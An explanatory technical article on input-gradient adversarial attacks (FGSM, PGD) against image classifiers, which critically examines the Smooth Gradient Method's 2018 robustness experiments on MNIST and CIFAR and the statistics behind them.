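# Input-space gradient updates and the Fast Gradient Sign Method as defences against adversarial examples

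## What are input gradient updates, and what is the Fast Gradient Sign Method?

An input gradient update is a small change to a neural network's input, usually the pixel values of an image, in a direction calculated from the input gradient. The input gradient measures how the network's error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) is a simple and widely used update of this kind. It shifts each pixel value by the same fixed amount, either up or down, depending on which raises the error.

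An attacker can apply an input gradient update to an image so that a trained classifier mislabels it, while a developer can apply such updates to the training images so that the classifier learns from harder examples and later resists attacks. *Hardening against adversarial examples with the smooth gradient method* (Mosca and Magoulas, 2018) proposes the Smooth Gradient Method for this second purpose. The method drops the sign operation from FGSM and lets the changes to the training images accumulate.

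### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign a wrong label they had chosen. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see.

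Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes of the same size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The direction of the change matters much more than its size, so an attacker needs a way to find the direction. Szegedy and colleagues ran a general-purpose optimiser separately for each image, which was too slow to repeat inside a training loop. The input gradient gives a direction with very little computation.

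### The input gradient

A classifier with ten classes turns an image into ten probabilities. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.01 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01. L(θ, x, y) denotes the loss, where θ is the network's weights, x is the input and y is the correct label.

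Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights. Backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers, using the chain rule to find the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. The training procedure then moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its derivative. The calculation normally stops at the weights of the first layer because the inputs are fixed data.

It can go one step further. Suppose that unit j of the first layer computes the weighted sum

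zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ + bⱼ

from the input values xᵢ, and that backpropagation has already reached this sum and found eⱼ, the derivative of the loss with respect to zⱼ. The derivative for the weight Wⱼᵢ is then eⱼxᵢ. The derivative for the input value xᵢ is

gᵢ = Σⱼ eⱼ Wⱼᵢ.

The input gradient, g, is the collection of all the gᵢ. Computing it takes one extra multiplication by the first layer's weights. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes how developers use backpropagation to compute the derivatives they need for learning, while attackers use it to compute the derivative with respect to the input.

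Mosca and Magoulas call g the residual error gradient at the inputs. Their printed formula computes g using the derivative of a first-layer weight with respect to the input. This is hard to take literally, because the weights stay fixed while the gradient is computed. The sum above is the standard form and is sufficient for their method.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so its input gradient has 784 entries. If one entry equals 0.5, raising that pixel value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. If the entry is negative, lowering the pixel value raises the loss.

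### One step along the sign

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a way to turn the input gradient into an adversarial example in one step:

x′ = x + ε sign(g)

The sign function replaces each positive entry of g with +1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly ε, regardless of the gradient's size. The attacker adds the update to x to increase the loss, whereas weight training subtracts its update from θ to reduce it.

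The sign comes from the way the attacker's limits are set. Suppose that no input value may change by more than ε, a limit called the perturbation budget. For small changes δ the loss behaves almost like a straight line, so

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

Each term of the sum is largest when δᵢ has the maximum allowed size, ε, and the same sign as gᵢ, so the best choice is δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). The loss then rises by about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|, which equals εmn for n input values with an average absolute gradient of m. This increase grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason adversarial examples exist, since thousands of negligible changes can add up to a large one in a network that is roughly linear in thousands of inputs.

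For logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, the straight-line argument is exact, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that a logistic regression model trained to tell a 3 from a 7 had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25. For a deep network, FGSM is an approximation, because the gradient describes how the loss changes at x and may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of ε.

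The meaning of a budget depends on the scale of the pixel values. Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, allows each value to change by at most eight of the original levels. A red value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128, and FGSM moves it to one of those two ends. Implementations also clip any value that would fall outside the range from 0 to 255. Some papers skip the division. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives ε on the 0–255 scale, so its ε = 8 is the same budget as 8/255. An image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255, the straight-line estimate of the rise in loss is about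 96 times the average absolute gradient.

Budgets on MNIST are much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, which is about 64 grey levels, and justified this by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. However, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could succeed.

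### FGSM as an attack and as training data

FGSM is first used to test a trained model. The tester holds the weights fixed, computes g for each test image with its correct label, takes the FGSM step, and counts how many of the altered images the model still classifies correctly. This count, which measures the model's resistance to the attack, is called an FGSM attack result.

The second use of FGSM is to generate training data. Each training step computes g with the current weights, perturbs the images in the current batch, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. The perturbations change as the weights do, and each new pass through the data starts from the original images. Training methods differ in how many unperturbed images they keep. Kurakin and colleagues, using the large photograph collection ImageNet, replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions.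 Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, trained only on perturbed images.

The phrase "compared with FGSM" may mean that a defended network withstands FGSM attacks better than an undefended one, or that the defence works better than FGSM training. Supporting the second claim requires comparison with a network trained on FGSM images. Mosca and Magoulas conclude that their method improves robustness "when compared to the Fast Gradient Sign method", but they used FGSM only to produce the test images, and their comparison network was trained normally.

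Mądry and colleagues fit both roles into one formula. Adversarial training, in their statement, looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

For the inner maximum, the attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation δ that increases the loss on an image the most. The developer then handles the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Ordinary training has only the outer part, and minimises the average loss on unaltered images. An FGSM attack tries to find the inner maximum in one step, and FGSM training uses the result in place of the true maximum.

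The procedure solves the inner problem by finding the worst perturbation, then updates the weights as though that perturbation were constant. This needs justification because the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem provides it for smooth functions, as long as the perturbation is the true maximiser. Neither condition quite holds here, because the networks contain units with kinks and the perturbations are only approximate maximisers. Mądry and colleagues used the procedure anyway and found that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

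### The 2014 experiment on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues were also the first to train on FGSM images. They used a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They trained it with dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. Their loss weighted each clean image and its FGSM version equally.

With 240 units per layer, FGSM training improved accuracy on clean images only slightly. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" then enlarged the network to 1,600 units per layer. Without FGSM training, the larger network overfitted slightly and did worse than the smaller one. The paper also switched to using the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean validation images had levelled off.

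| Error rate on MNIST test images | Without FGSM training | With FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, 240 units per layer | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Clean images, 1,600 units per layer | 1.14% | 0.782% |
| FGSM images, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 17.9% |

The 0.782% error rate is an average over five runs, four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. It was the best published result for networks that use no information about how the pixels are arranged, though it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%. The experiment does show a gain on clean images, but only of a few dozen test digits out of 10,000.

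The change in adversarial error is much larger, and two control runs link it to the gradient. One run randomly added or subtracted ε at each pixel of the training images, and the other added uniform noise between −ε and ε. The resulting networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, respectively. Random noise mostly cancels out when the network sums over hundreds of inputs, so adding it rarely makes a training image harder to classify.

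The FGSM-trained network remained somewhat vulnerable. When it misclassified an adversarial image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. The 17.9% error rate was also measured against the same one-step attack used in training, so it doesn't show how well the network would resist an attacker who takes more than one step.

### Measuring robustness

Defended classifiers are evaluated on both clean and adversarial accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a specified attack at a specified strength. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had 99.2% clean accuracy and 6.4% adversarial accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.3.

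A measured adversarial accuracy needs to be reported with the name of the attack, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist within the budget. The measurement is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy under the best possible attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under a stronger attack with the same budget.

That stronger attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one large one. It begins at the original image or at a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the input gradient afresh at the current image and moves every value by a small amount η along the sign. Any value that has left the budget then goes back to the nearest permitted one, which is the "projection" in the name:

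xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + η sign(gₜ)), to within ε of the original x.

With ε = 8 and η = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 120 can rise to 128 in four steps. A fifth step upwards would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the next step lowers the value. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. Testers often repeat the attack from several random starting points and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

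The tester must still choose PGD's settings, most importantly the step size, and a bad choice makes a defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed those choices by building AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that begin with a step of 2ε and halve it whenever progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients but follows a different scheme. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image, so it can still succeed where the gradients are useless. An image counts towards the adversarial accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

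Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but two cases, measured a lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers had reported. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and it has since become a common benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its adversarial accuracy, since another attack may have found adversarial examples that AutoAttack's four attacks missed. The leaderboard covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) described it.

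## How does the Smooth Gradient Method change the training data?

The Smooth Gradient Method (SGM) changes the training images as well as the weights. After the network processes an image, SGM adds a multiple of the input gradient to that image, and the next epoch, or full pass through the training data, starts from the altered version. SGM changes the images to raise the error, whereas researchers who used backpropagation to change a network's inputs more than 25 years earlier did so to lower it.

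### From word vectors to images

In 1991, Miikkulainen and Dyer described an early system of this kind called FGREP (Forming Global Representations with Extended backPropagation). FGREP stores each word as a vector, a list of numbers, in a shared table called the lexicon. The vectors are random at first. When a network reads a word, backpropagation continues past the first layer of weights to the word's vector, and the training program adjusts the vector to reduce the error. The new vector replaces the old one in the lexicon, so the next sentence containing the word uses it.

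In *A PDP Architecture for Processing Sentences with Relative Clauses*, Miikkulainen trained four networks this way to parse and paraphrase sentences. All four updated the same lexicon, so each vector had to suit four tasks, and words with similar uses ended up with similar vectors.

Changing the data during training can cause problems. Kleiweg and Nerbonne found this in *An FGREP Investigation into Phonotactics*, where they trained a network to predict the next letter of Dutch words. Letters with similar roles, such as l and r, acquired similar vectors, but the vectors drew so close together that the network had trouble telling letters apart. A scoring threshold that accepted about 66% of the training words also accepted 28% of random strings. They then added a step that spread the vectors out, and a new threshold accepted 87% of the training words and 13% of random strings. They also noted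 that FGREP has no fixed target to optimise, because each update changes the task, possibly into one whose best solution is worse. The same is true of SGM.

*Learning input features representations in deep learning* (Mosca and Magoulas, 2016) extended the idea to deep networks, including convolutional ones. It proposed that the error remaining at the inputs could adapt the training data and speed up convergence. Mosca's research poster, *Towards the creation of Deep Learning-Aware Ensembles*, lists input updates as one way to speed up convergence on images. His project needed faster training to make it practical to combine many networks into ensembles. The poster does not mention adversarial attacks.

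In the 2018 paper, Mosca and Magoulas kept the update rule, noticed that it resembled the FGSM formula, and made robustness a goal. They cite FGREP as the foundation of their approach, but FGREP improves the word vectors in a lexicon, which the finished system still looks up whenever it processes a word. A finished image classifier no longer uses its training images, and the new images it receives have not been updated, so SGM can help only through its effect on the weights.

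### The rule and the order of steps

The SGM rule is

x(t+1) = x(t) + λ g(t)

where x(t) is a training image at epoch t, g(t) is its input gradient under the weights at that point, and λ is the input learning rate. One backward pass supplies both a weight update that lowers the loss and an input update that raises it.

Mosca and Magoulas give equations and no step-by-step algorithm, but the equations imply this order:

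1. **Forward pass.** The network classifies the stored image x(t), and the program computes the loss.
2. **Weight update.** Backpropagation finds the derivative for each weight and, one stage further back, g(t). The program moves the weights to lower the loss.
3. **Input update.** The program adds λg(t) to the image.
4. **Storage.** The changed image x(t+1) replaces x(t) in the training set, ready for the next epoch.

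The network is trained on the original images only in the first epoch. SGM takes less computation than FGSM training because it needs only one forward and backward pass, while FGSM training needs one to find the perturbation and another to train on the result. However, SGM has to store an altered copy of the whole training set.

Because stored images are reused, the network also trains on outdated perturbations. The MNIST training set in the 2018 experiments had 50,000 images. With batches of 100, for example, the program would update the weights 500 times between two visits to the same image.

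The table tracks one pixel value that starts at 0.50, with λ = 0.2 for SGM and a step size of 0.1 for FGSM training. It uses the same gradients for both methods to keep the comparison simple.

| Epoch | Input gradient | Stored value after the SGM update | Value used in FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

FGSM training returns to 0.50 before every step and always moves by 0.1. SGM starts from the last stored value and moves by an amount proportional to the gradient. After t epochs the stored image is

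x(t) = x(0) + λ [g(0) + g(1) + … + g(t−1)].

The rule does not limit this sum. Mosca and Magoulas point out that without the sign function, a change can be any real number. SGM has no budget ε and no projection back towards the original image, unlike PGD or the similar iterative gradient sign method that *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes.

A training image could in principle drift until it no longer looks like its class, while keeping its old label. The drift may well stay small in practice, since input gradients tend to shrink as the network becomes confident and may change direction between epochs. Mosca and Magoulas show pictures of the updates from the first nine epochs and say that the updates appear small. However, each picture shows a normalised update from a single epoch, and they do not report the total distance between a stored image and its original.

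### Why the authors expected robustness

In their 2018 paper, Mosca and Magoulas equate SGM with "the continuous online creation of new adversarial examples", which the network learns to resist. Each input update raises the loss on an image, so the network makes a larger error on that image in the next epoch and its weights change more. They expect these larger weight updates to make the network less sensitive to such changes in the input.

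Suppose a classifier with a single layer of weights gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, so the error signal at its output is 0.10. If λ = 0.2 and the squares of the weights add up to 10, one SGM update lowers the probability to about 0.88 and raises the error signal to 0.12. Each weight's derivative is the error signal times an input value, so the next weight update is about a fifth larger.

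The same mechanism serves the older goal of faster convergence. Mosca and Magoulas update the inputs with the aim of "maximising the internal gradients of the network" in the next epoch. These gradients are the derivatives inside the network that drive the weight updates.

Larger internal gradients do not in themselves make a network robust. The input gradient, gᵢ = Σⱼ eⱼWⱼᵢ, contains the same error signals eⱼ as the weight derivatives, so an update that enlarges one usually enlarges the other. To become robust, the network must learn weights over the following epochs that make the loss flatter around each image.

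Whether it does so depends partly on the age of the perturbation. Let h be the gradient that SGM has added to an image, held constant while the weights θ change. For a small λ, the loss on the altered image is approximately

L(θ, x + λh, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + λ Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ

where g is the input gradient under the current weights. If h is also fresh, so that h = g, a weight update that lowers this loss is the same, to a first approximation, as one that lowers

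L(θ, x, y) + (λ/2) Σᵢ gᵢ².

The second term penalises large input gradients directly, which is itself a defence. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) trains networks on a loss of this form and traces the technique to Drucker and LeCun, who implemented it in 1991 as "double backpropagation". The penalty measures the gradient's size differently for different attacks. When the attack limits how much each pixel can change, the penalty uses the square of Σᵢ |gᵢ|, the sum that determines how much FGSM raises the loss.

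In SGM, h comes from earlier epochs. The term Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ falls if the current gradient shrinks, but it also falls if the gradient keeps its size and turns away from the old direction. Turning gives no protection against an attacker who computes the gradient of the finished network. SGM therefore penalises the size of the input gradient only indirectly. Mosca and Magoulas mention adding an input-gradient term to the loss, but only as future work.

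### Negative learning rates

The earlier work recommended values of λ from 0 to 1. After further experiments, Mosca and Magoulas reported that values from −1 to 1 also work well and suggested searching this range for the best value.

Their explanation cannot cover the negative half of the range. For a small step, adding λg to an image changes the loss by about

Σᵢ gᵢ(λgᵢ) = λ Σᵢ gᵢ².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the sign of the rate λ decides whether the loss goes up or down. If the squares add up to 0.5, a λ of 0.2 raises the loss by about 0.1, and a λ of −0.2 lowers it by the same amount. A negative λ makes each training image easier to classify, as FGREP did with its word vectors. The network is then not trained on adversarial examples generated from its own gradients, and its internal gradients tend to become smaller.

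The range also includes λ = 0, which is ordinary training. Mosca and Magoulas don't say whether "work well" refers to speed, clean accuracy or adversarial accuracy. If they meant clean accuracy, the remark shows only that the updates do little harm in either direction. If negative rates also improved adversarial accuracy, that would need another explanation. This is possible, since moving inputs down the loss can also serve as a defence, but the robustness results in the 2018 paper all come from networks trained with λ = 0.2.

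### Random noise and augmentation

Developers often alter training images at random to add variety, a practice called data augmentation. This complicates SGM because the earlier work's proof that the input gradient is computable doesn't hold when random noise or distortions also change the inputs. Mosca and Magoulas acknowledge this and offer an additional argument for random changes that average out to zero.

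They begin with noise alone. At each epoch the training program adds random noise n(t) to the stored image, so that after t epochs

x(t) = x(0) + n(0) + n(1) + … + n(t−1).

The noise has a mean of zero at every epoch, so the expected value of its sum is also zero. They also assume that the variances of the noise terms add up to a finite number, so they conclude that the expected gradient at the noisy image is approximately the gradient at the original image. They then substitute the SGM updates and conclude that the expected training image equals the expected value of the original plus its accumulated updates.

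The argument requires the noise to be stationary, so that its variance stays the same over time, and also requires the variances to have a finite sum over endless epochs. These assumptions conflict unless the variance is zero. If the variance is v at every epoch and the draws are independent, the total variance after t epochs is tv, which grows without limit for any nonzero v. Mosca and Magoulas write that most random noise satisfies the finite-sum condition because it usually comes from a Gaussian distribution. A Gaussian distribution has a finite variance, but adding that variance at every epoch still gives an infinite sum unless it is zero.

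The growth matters within an ordinary training run. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, so after 100 epochs the accumulated variance and standard deviation are both 1. Szegedy and colleagues found MNIST digits barely readable at this level. The accumulated variance would stay finite if the noise faded quickly, for example with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.033 in the first three epochs, but then the noise would not be stationary.

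Another gap lies in the step from the noise to the gradient. Writing N for the accumulated noise, the argument replaces the average gradient over many noisy images with the gradient at the average image:

E[g(x + N)] = g(x + E[N]) = g(x).

Here E means the expected value. The formula is exact for all zero-mean noise only if the gradient is a linear function of the input, so that errors on one side cancel errors on the other. The gradient of a neural network's loss is generally nonlinear.

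A classifier with one input and a weight of 1 shows the size of the error. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient at an input of 2 is −0.119. If the noise adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, the input becomes either 4, where the gradient is −0.018, or 0, where it is −0.5. The average is −0.259, more than twice the original value. If the noise adds or subtracts only 0.2, the average is −0.121, very close to the original. The approximation can therefore be good for small noise, but noise with a finite total variance is not necessarily small.

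The final equation has the same weakness. The noise terms average to zero, but SGM computes each update at a noisy image, so the noise also affects the accumulated updates. Without the step above, we can't conclude that these match the updates SGM would have made without noise. An equation about the average training image is also weak evidence of robustness, which depends on the weights the network learns from individual images.

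Common forms of augmentation don't meet the zero-mean condition. Mosca and Magoulas used elastic distortions on MNIST, which imitate the irregularities of handwriting. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they used random rotations, zooms and horizontal flips. If a pixel has a value of 0.9 and its mirror image has a value of 0.1, a horizontal flip changes the pixel by −0.8. If the image is flipped half of the time, the average change is −0.4, not zero.

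The 2018 paper also does not specify which image receives the update when augmentation is used. If the network sees a flipped aeroplane, the input gradient matches the pixel positions in the flipped image. Adding it to the stored original would put the left wing's change on the right wing, unless the program first flips the gradient back. If the program instead adds the gradient to the flipped copy and then makes a new copy from the original for the next epoch, the update is lost before the network can train on it. Either mistake could weaken the method, and the gain in adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mostly disappeared when Mosca and Magoulas used augmentation.

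## What did the 2018 experiments show?

SGM clearly improved resistance to FGSM attacks in three of the eight settings that Mosca and Magoulas tested. All three were convolutional networks trained without data augmentation. A fourth network improved slightly, and the other four didn't improve. The largest improvement came on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under one attack rose from 51.20% to 66.86%, but ordinary data augmentation alone raised it to 74.24%.

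### The design

Mosca and Magoulas compared each SGM network with a control network of the same structure, trained in the ordinary way. They used a fully connected network on MNIST and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained each with and without augmentation, for a total of eight settings.

The fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, had five hidden layers, shrinking from 2,500 units to 500. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so the same weights apply to every part of it. The MNIST version had two layers of 64 filters followed by 1,024 fully connected units. The CIFAR version was deeper, though still small enough to train quickly. Every data set had 10,000 test images, so a difference of one percentage point equals 100 images.

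Mosca and Magoulas trained each network five times and reported the median accuracy. In each run, the control and SGM networks started from the same random weights, so good starting weights would help both. Five runs are few, but some networks took more than 24 hours to train on a single graphics processor. The results tables do not include the variation between runs, so it is hard to tell whether small differences in accuracy are due to chance.

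All the SGM networks used an input learning rate of 0.2, and the FGSM attacks had strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The 2018 paper writes both quantities as λ with a bar, but the four values in its table of attack results are attack strengths. Because the experiments used only one input learning rate, they don't show how robustness changes with it.

### Accuracy on clean images

SGM made almost no difference to clean accuracy.

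| Network and data | Control | SGM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.81% | 98.93% | +0.12 |
| MNIST, fully connected, augmented | 99.03% | 99.01% | −0.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.48% | 99.49% | +0.01 |
| MNIST, convolutional, augmented | 99.55% | 99.64% | +0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.51% | 90.48% | −0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 93.06% | 93.11% | +0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.87% | 65.84% | −0.03 |
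| CIFAR-100, augmented | 70.02% | 70.45% | +0.43 |

Mosca and Magoulas checked these differences with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then compares the total rank of the gains with that of the losses. The gains' ranks total 27 and the losses' ranks total 9. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23), so the result is not good evidence that they differ.

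The 2018 paper misstates this result when it says that the test "rejects the hypothesis that the two experiments are significantly different". A Wilcoxon test can only reject, or fail to reject, the hypothesis that there is no difference. Here it failed to reject that hypothesis, which does not show that the methods are equal. Still, the largest loss in the table is 0.03 points, or three test images, so the claim that SGM did no harm to clean accuracy is reasonable for these networks.

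The evidence that SGM improves clean accuracy is weaker. Mosca and Magoulas say that their earlier work found a significant improvement with λ = 1, and that they chose λ = 0.2 for the new experiments because they wanted robustness. The two claimed benefits therefore come from different values of λ. No network in the 2018 results had both a significant gain in clean accuracy and a gain in adversarial accuracy.

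They also plotted test error during training for the two unaugmented MNIST networks. The fully connected SGM network followed its control closely at first, then kept improving after the control had levelled off. The convolutional SGM network was marginally better than its control at most epochs. These curves are stronger evidence of a slightly lower final error than of faster learning, since the errors of the paired networks fell at nearly the same pace in the early epochs.

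### Accuracy under FGSM attack

The next table gives adversarial accuracy, with the control network first and the SGM network second in each cell.

| Network and data | Strength 0.001 | Strength 0.01 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.77 / 98.79% | 98.59 / 98.56% | 94.61 / 94.68% | 83.31 / 83.14% |
| MNIST, fully connected, augmented | 99.03 / 98.91% | 98.78 / 98.78% | 95.10 / 95.06% | 84.24 / 84.34% |
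| MNIST, convolutional | 99.47 / 99.45% | 99.01 / 99.21% | 84.16 / 89.01% | 61.10 / 66.93% |
| MNIST, convolutional, augmented | 99.54 / 99.62% | 99.33 / 99.39% | 91.47 / 92.20% | 71.55 / 73.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.82 / 90.18% | 82.40 / 87.81% | 51.20 / 66.86% | 40.53 / 52.57% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 92.98 / 93.00% | 91.49 / 91.33% | 74.24 / 74.06% | 59.50 / 58.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.61 / 65.55% | 53.26 / 62.59% | 26.19 / 40.92% | 19.01 / 27.38% |
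| CIFAR-100, augmented | 69.78 / 70.12% | 67.76 / 68.08% | 48.47 / 48.29% | 32.77 / 32.12% |

The three convolutional networks trained without augmentation gained an average of 6.5 points over the four strengths. With augmentation, the average gain was 0.1 points. Only one augmented network gained noticeably, the convolutional one on MNIST, which improved by 1.93 points at strength 0.2. Both augmented CIFAR networks did slightly worse with SGM at strengths 0.1 and 0.2.

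The average of 6.5 points depends on which attack strengths it includes. At a strength of 0.001, the attack lowers the control networks' accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so that column is close to a second measurement of clean accuracy. The three unaugmented convolutional networks gained an average of 0.4 points at that strength, 5.0 at 0.01, 11.7 at 0.1 and 8.7 at 0.2.

The fully connected network gained nothing from SGM, with or without augmentation. Its control was much harder to fool than the convolutional one. At strength 0.2, that control classified 83.31% of the attacked digits correctly, while the best convolutional network, trained with both SGM and augmentation, managed 73.48%. On MNIST, the choice of network mattered more than the input updates. Any general claim that SGM hardens neural networks would need to explain this result, which the 2018 paper doesn't discuss.

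### Augmentation compared with input updates

Every network was trained with and without augmentation, so the results also show what each technique achieves on its own. The figures below are for attacks of strength 0.1.

| Network and data | Neither | SGM only | Augmentation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 84.16% | 89.01% | 91.47% | 92.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.20% | 66.86% | 74.24% | 74.06% |
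| CIFAR-100 | 26.19% | 40.92% | 48.47% | 48.29% |

Augmentation alone beats SGM alone in all three rows. It also does so at the other strengths and for the fully connected network, in all 16 possible comparisons.

Part of this advantage comes from higher accuracy on unaltered images, but augmentation also reduces the accuracy lost to the attack. On CIFAR-10, an attack of strength 0.1 lowers the plain control network's accuracy by 39.3 points. The drop is 23.6 points with SGM alone and 18.8 with augmentation alone.

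SGM gave no further benefit to networks trained with data augmentation on either CIFAR data set. This matters to developers deciding whether to use SGM, because they usually train image classifiers with augmentation. The updates may fail to accumulate properly when the images keep changing, or augmentation may already provide most of the available benefit. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

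### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Mosca and Magoulas report that the gains in adversarial accuracy are significant at the 0.005 level on a Wilcoxon test. They don't say which values they entered, but running the test on the 32 pairs in the attack table gives a similar result. One pair is tied. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, describes a version of the test that ignores a single tie, which leaves 21 gains and 10 losses.

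The ranks from 1 to 31 add up to 496. The gains account for 385 of this total and the losses for 111. If SGM had no effect, each side would be expected to have 248, with a standard deviation of about 51. The result is therefore

z = (111 − 248) / 51.0 ≈ −2.7

standard deviations from the expected value. This gives p ≈ 0.004 for a one-sided test, which only asks whether SGM is better, and p ≈ 0.007 for a two-sided test, which also allows for its being worse. The published claim matches the one-sided result.

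However, the calculation wrongly treats the differences as independent. Each row of the table comes from the same trained networks and the same 10,000 test images. The attacks are also closely related, because FGSM computes one sign pattern for each image, so the perturbation at strength 0.2 is double the one at 0.1, apart from any clipping. A network that resists one will often resist the other. Testing at 0.05 and 0.15 as well would probably have produced more large differences and a smaller p-value, even without training any new networks.

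The three unaugmented convolutional networks account for the eight largest differences and 275 of the 385 points of rank in SGM's favour.

A simple correction is to average the results across the four strengths, so that each setting counts once. Four of the eight averages are gains and four are losses. The gains are larger, with a total rank of 26 against 10, but the p-value rises to about 0.16 one-sided or 0.31 two-sided. With eight values, a one-sided p-value below 0.005 is possible only if all eight favour SGM.

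Even a sample size of eight may be too high, because four of the settings use MNIST and two use each of the CIFAR collections. Demšar defines the sample size for comparisons of this kind as the number of data sets, because separate data sets provide independent measurements. With three data sets, the one-sided p-value would have been 1/8, or 0.125, even if SGM had improved the average on all of them, so no outcome could have been significant at the usual 0.05 level.

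The large gains are still worth taking seriously. At strength 0.1, the SGM network classified 1,566 more CIFAR-10 test images correctly than its control, and 1,473 more on CIFAR-100. With 10,000 test images, the sampling uncertainty for an accuracy near 50% is only about half a point. Training runs also vary, but that variation would have to be very large to produce gaps of about 15 points in the medians of five matched runs on two data sets. The size of these gaps is better evidence than the p-value, but for a narrower claim about convolutional networks trained without augmentation.

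### What the attack measured

The experiments used FGSM only as an attack, not as a defence. Comparing SGM with FGSM training would need a third network in each setting, with the same structure and starting weights as the other two.

The MNIST results of Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that an FGSM-trained network would have been hard to beat on this test, since their FGSM training removed 80% of the errors on FGSM images. SGM removed 15% of the convolutional MNIST network's errors at strength 0.2, cutting the error rate from 38.90% to 33.07%. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack strengths were different, and FGSM training has the advantage of preparing a network for exactly this attack.

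It is also not entirely clear how Mosca and Magoulas produced the attack images. FGSM normally uses the gradients of the network under attack, so the control and SGM networks should each face their own set of images. But they write that they constructed "an adversarial test set" and compared the trained models on it, which could mean that both networks saw the same images. If the images came from the control network's gradients, the SGM network faced an attack aimed at a different network, which is usually easier to withstand.

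Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial images made with its own gradients, but only 40.9% of those made with the gradients of their FGSM-trained network. This gap of 48.5 percentage points is three times SGM's best gain.

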